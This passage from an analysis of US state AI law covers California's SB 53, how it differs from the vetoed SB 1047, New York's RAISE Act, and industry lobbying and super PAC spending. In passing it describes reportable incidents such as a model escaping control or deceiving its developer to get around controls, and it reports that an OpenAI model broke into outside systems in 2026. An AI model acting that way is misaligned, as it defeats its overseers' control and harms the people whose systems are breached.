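Along with the veto, Newsom named three people to help lead the state's work on "responsible guardrails" for generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had worked at Google and recently founded the startup World Labs; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research. Cuéllar was also president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published its own analysis of the bill and the veto.

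The Japan Times (2024) reported that Newsom asked the experts to focus on "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis". He had used almost the same words in his veto message to describe what the bill lacked. He also told state agencies to expand their assessments of potential catastrophic events involving AI.

Li's selection added to the debate over Newsom's motives. On the Lawfare podcast, Kevin Frazier, a law professor, named her among those who had worried that the bill would hamper academic research with open-source models. Mowshowitz concluded from her role, and from Newsom's interest in regulating uses, that Andreessen Horowitz had swayed the governor in the end. But Newsom's choice of an adviser after the veto is weak evidence of who persuaded him to issue it.

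Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group. A year later, his next bill, SB 53, drew directly on the report Newsom had commissioned, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* noted.

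## SB 53 and other state AI bills, 2025–2026

After the veto, the Journal's coverage of state AI rules is easiest to follow through the money raised to fight them. In August 2025, the Journal reported on Leading the Future, a new network built around a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Fortune relayed parts of the article on 26 August in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). According to Fortune, the Journal said the group would mostly agree with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The group's two leaders told the Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation".

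Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (25 August 2025) confirms the sum and the main donors, who included Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Neither account lists OpenAI itself as a donor.

The industry had recently lost a fight in Congress over a 10-year ban on state AI regulation. The House had included the ban in its version of President Trump's tax bill. In June, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called its inclusion a "stunning demonstration" of the industry's influence in Washington. The Senate then removed the ban after members of both parties objected. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Leading the Future planned to start work in New York, California, Illinois and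 Ohio.

Federal filings show that the super PAC raised less than the announced $100 million. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that it raised $50.1 million in 2025, although the group said in early 2026 that its total had passed $125 million. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the announced total, which by then included affiliated groups, at more than $140 million. The super PAC had raised another $25 million in the first quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, bringing the total in its filings to about $75 million. The rest of the announced money may have gone to affiliates or consisted of pledges.

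The Journal returned to the subject on 27 November 2025 with *Tech Titans Amass Multimillion-Dollar War Chests to Fight AI Regulation* (Nelson, 2025), which described billionaires, tech leaders "and their opponents" raising money for the 2026 midterm elections. A copyright blog reproduces the headline and opening lines, which give the argument that a patchwork of state laws would slow the United States in its race with China. The argument for state laws may well come later in the article.

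The Journal may have covered the passage or signing of SB 53, but no excerpt or summary seems to be available outside its paywall. This section therefore relies on the law's text, official documents and other news outlets.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the final Senate vote on 13 September 2025 as 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

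The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published its report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the final vote, lists which of the report's ideas the bill adopted. The experts wanted companies to disclose how they assess and limit the risks of their models. They compared keeping this information secret to the tobacco industry hiding its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. They also recommended a system for reporting incidents and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no existing law.

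GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law as signed. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before.

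A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days with a justification.

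When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller company's report covers little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office stay confidential.

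SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than SB 1047 defined "critical harm". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. An attack by a human hacker who used a model as an assistant would probably fall outside the cyberattack clause, though SB 1047's broader version could have covered it. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's open-ended category for other grave harms.

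Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts only four kinds of event as incidents: theft of model weights that leads to death or bodily injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

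This gap became important in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into outside systems. Under the law's definitions, developers must report a break-in that injures nobody only if it meets the deception test or does catastrophic damage. SB 1047's reporting rule could have applied even if nobody was hurt.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The rules also cover models below the computing threshold if a frontier developer made them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also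 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill in September, so the rules do not protect an outside tester hired to look for dangerous behavior.

### How it differs from SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost | More than 10^26 operations at any cost |
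| Main duties fall on | Every developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | Required before release; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | The company describes its own approach and must follow it |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
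| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, in line with the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but lawmakers dropped the requirement in the September amendments as a late concession. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

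Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. That description is fair, since SB 53 sets no standard of care for the model itself. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, so a company could publish an undemanding framework and comply with it fully.

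SB 53 is in one respect easier to enforce than SB 1047, whose largest penalties depended on actual harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalize a large developer for a missing document, a misleading statement or a failure to follow its own framework. However, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

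### The veto explanation a year later

In 2024, the Journal reported two objections to SB 1047, that it covered only the biggest models and that it ignored how people used them. Both also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed.

SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. An earlier version also covered some models below that threshold, but lawmakers removed them in the September amendments, shortly before the bill went to Newsom. The law's findings state that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need another law then. SB 53 drops SB 1047's minimum training cost, so a model above the compute threshold will still be covered once it becomes cheap to train. But a developer with revenue of $500 million or less would have only the lighter duties.

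A developer must list a model's intended uses, but has the same obligations whether customers use the model in a hospital or to write advertising copy.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, raised Newsom's old objection against the new bill. They wrote that it should "focus on model risk, not developer size" and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. They also quoted his expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Newsom signed the bill anyway. The groups' letter shows that the bill's industry critics were also using his argument, though it does not prove that he got it from them in 2024.

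SB 53 addressed some of Newsom's other complaints. He had wanted a law based on evidence, and SB 53 drew on a report by experts he chose and will produce more evidence through its disclosures. It also dropped the "stringent standards" he had objected to. He had asked for rules that could keep pace with the technology, but SB 53 is arguably weaker on this point than the bill he vetoed. SB 1047 let a state agency change the computing threshold, while SB 53 only has the Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the legislature each year from 2027. His veto message had also called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but SB 53's $1 million cap on penalties is hard to describe as severe.

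Newsom would not have signed SB 53 if he had insisted on covering smaller models, so the gaps in SB 1047 probably mattered less to him than its burdens. He may still have believed what he wrote about small models and been willing to leave them for later once the rules for large ones were mild. Federal politics had also changed, since Congress had come close to forbidding state AI laws altogether.

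The California governor's office presented SB 53 as a way to protect the public while "continuing to spur innovation" (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the final vote. It would have preferred a federal law but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its letter to lawmakers contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company said that it and several competitors already published safety frameworks, so supporting the bill required relatively little of it. It argued for making the practice compulsory because competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety programs. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly said that SB 53 "codifies" the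 companies' voluntary commitments.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Industry Insider — California, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's letter to Newsom warned of duplicative and burdensome requirements. Gizmodo wrote that the company signaled opposition to California's regulations without naming SB 53. Both descriptions could be right if the letter argued against state rules in general. After Newsom signed the bill, the United States Studies Centre described OpenAI and Meta as offering "soft support" while still warning about a patchwork of state laws.

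KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta called the new law a positive step. Before the vote, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill, and Gizmodo listed Meta, Google and Amazon among the companies that belong to such groups. A company can speak well of a bill in public while its trade association opposes it, so counting only companies' own statements probably understates the opposition.

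Andreessen Horowitz remained openly critical of SB 53. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, told Reuters that the bill's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to lead on AI, which would leave startups facing 50 different sets of rules. Few startups had reason to worry about SB 53 itself, because it applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and training such a model is extremely expensive.

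### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating major changes. The Journal covered the signing in an article by Isabelle Bousquette. According to a two-sentence summary of the article on a news aggregator, companies with at least $500 million in revenue must publish safety protocols and disclose incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million.

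Other sources support most of this. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed. Under Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly has more time. The revenue threshold may not apply to every duty. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), incident reporting covers "both big and small models", and SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents.

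Hochul had first proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described the final version as a rewrite based on the California law, with a few stronger measures that legislators won back. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the rules take effect in January 2027 and that developers will pay fees to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It also reported that developers will be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events their systems enable. That is surprising for a law modeled on SB 53, which creates no such liability.

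According to the summary of the Journal's article, the bill's sponsor called it the strongest AI safety law in the country. That claim is defensible when the law is compared with SB 53, since it has faster reporting, higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated regulator. But the law was much weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed in June.

McCune was right that another state would follow California. But because Hochul started from California's text, the two laws are far more similar than "patchwork" suggests, and a company that complies with one has done much of the work needed to comply with the other. The main extra burden is reporting to two states on different deadlines.

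### Federal pressure and the 2026 elections

A week before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order generally cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and Congress had already declined to pass the 10-year ban. Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers meet the law's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent.

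The argument then moved into election campaigns. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Citing federal filings, NPR reported in a story carried by WYSU (2026) that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent more than $15 million on messages for and against Bores by late June. An early attack ad said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" and "crush innovation". NPR also described the super PACs behind the attacks as tied to OpenAI's investors, which is more precise than linking them to the company.

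Anthropic, on the other side, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). One of those super PACs, Public First PAC, had about $494,000 left at the end of June, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million even after sending $20 million to its affiliates. These balances exaggerate the gap between the two camps, because Public First PAC had just transferred $3.3 million and its balance does not include the nonprofit's own money.
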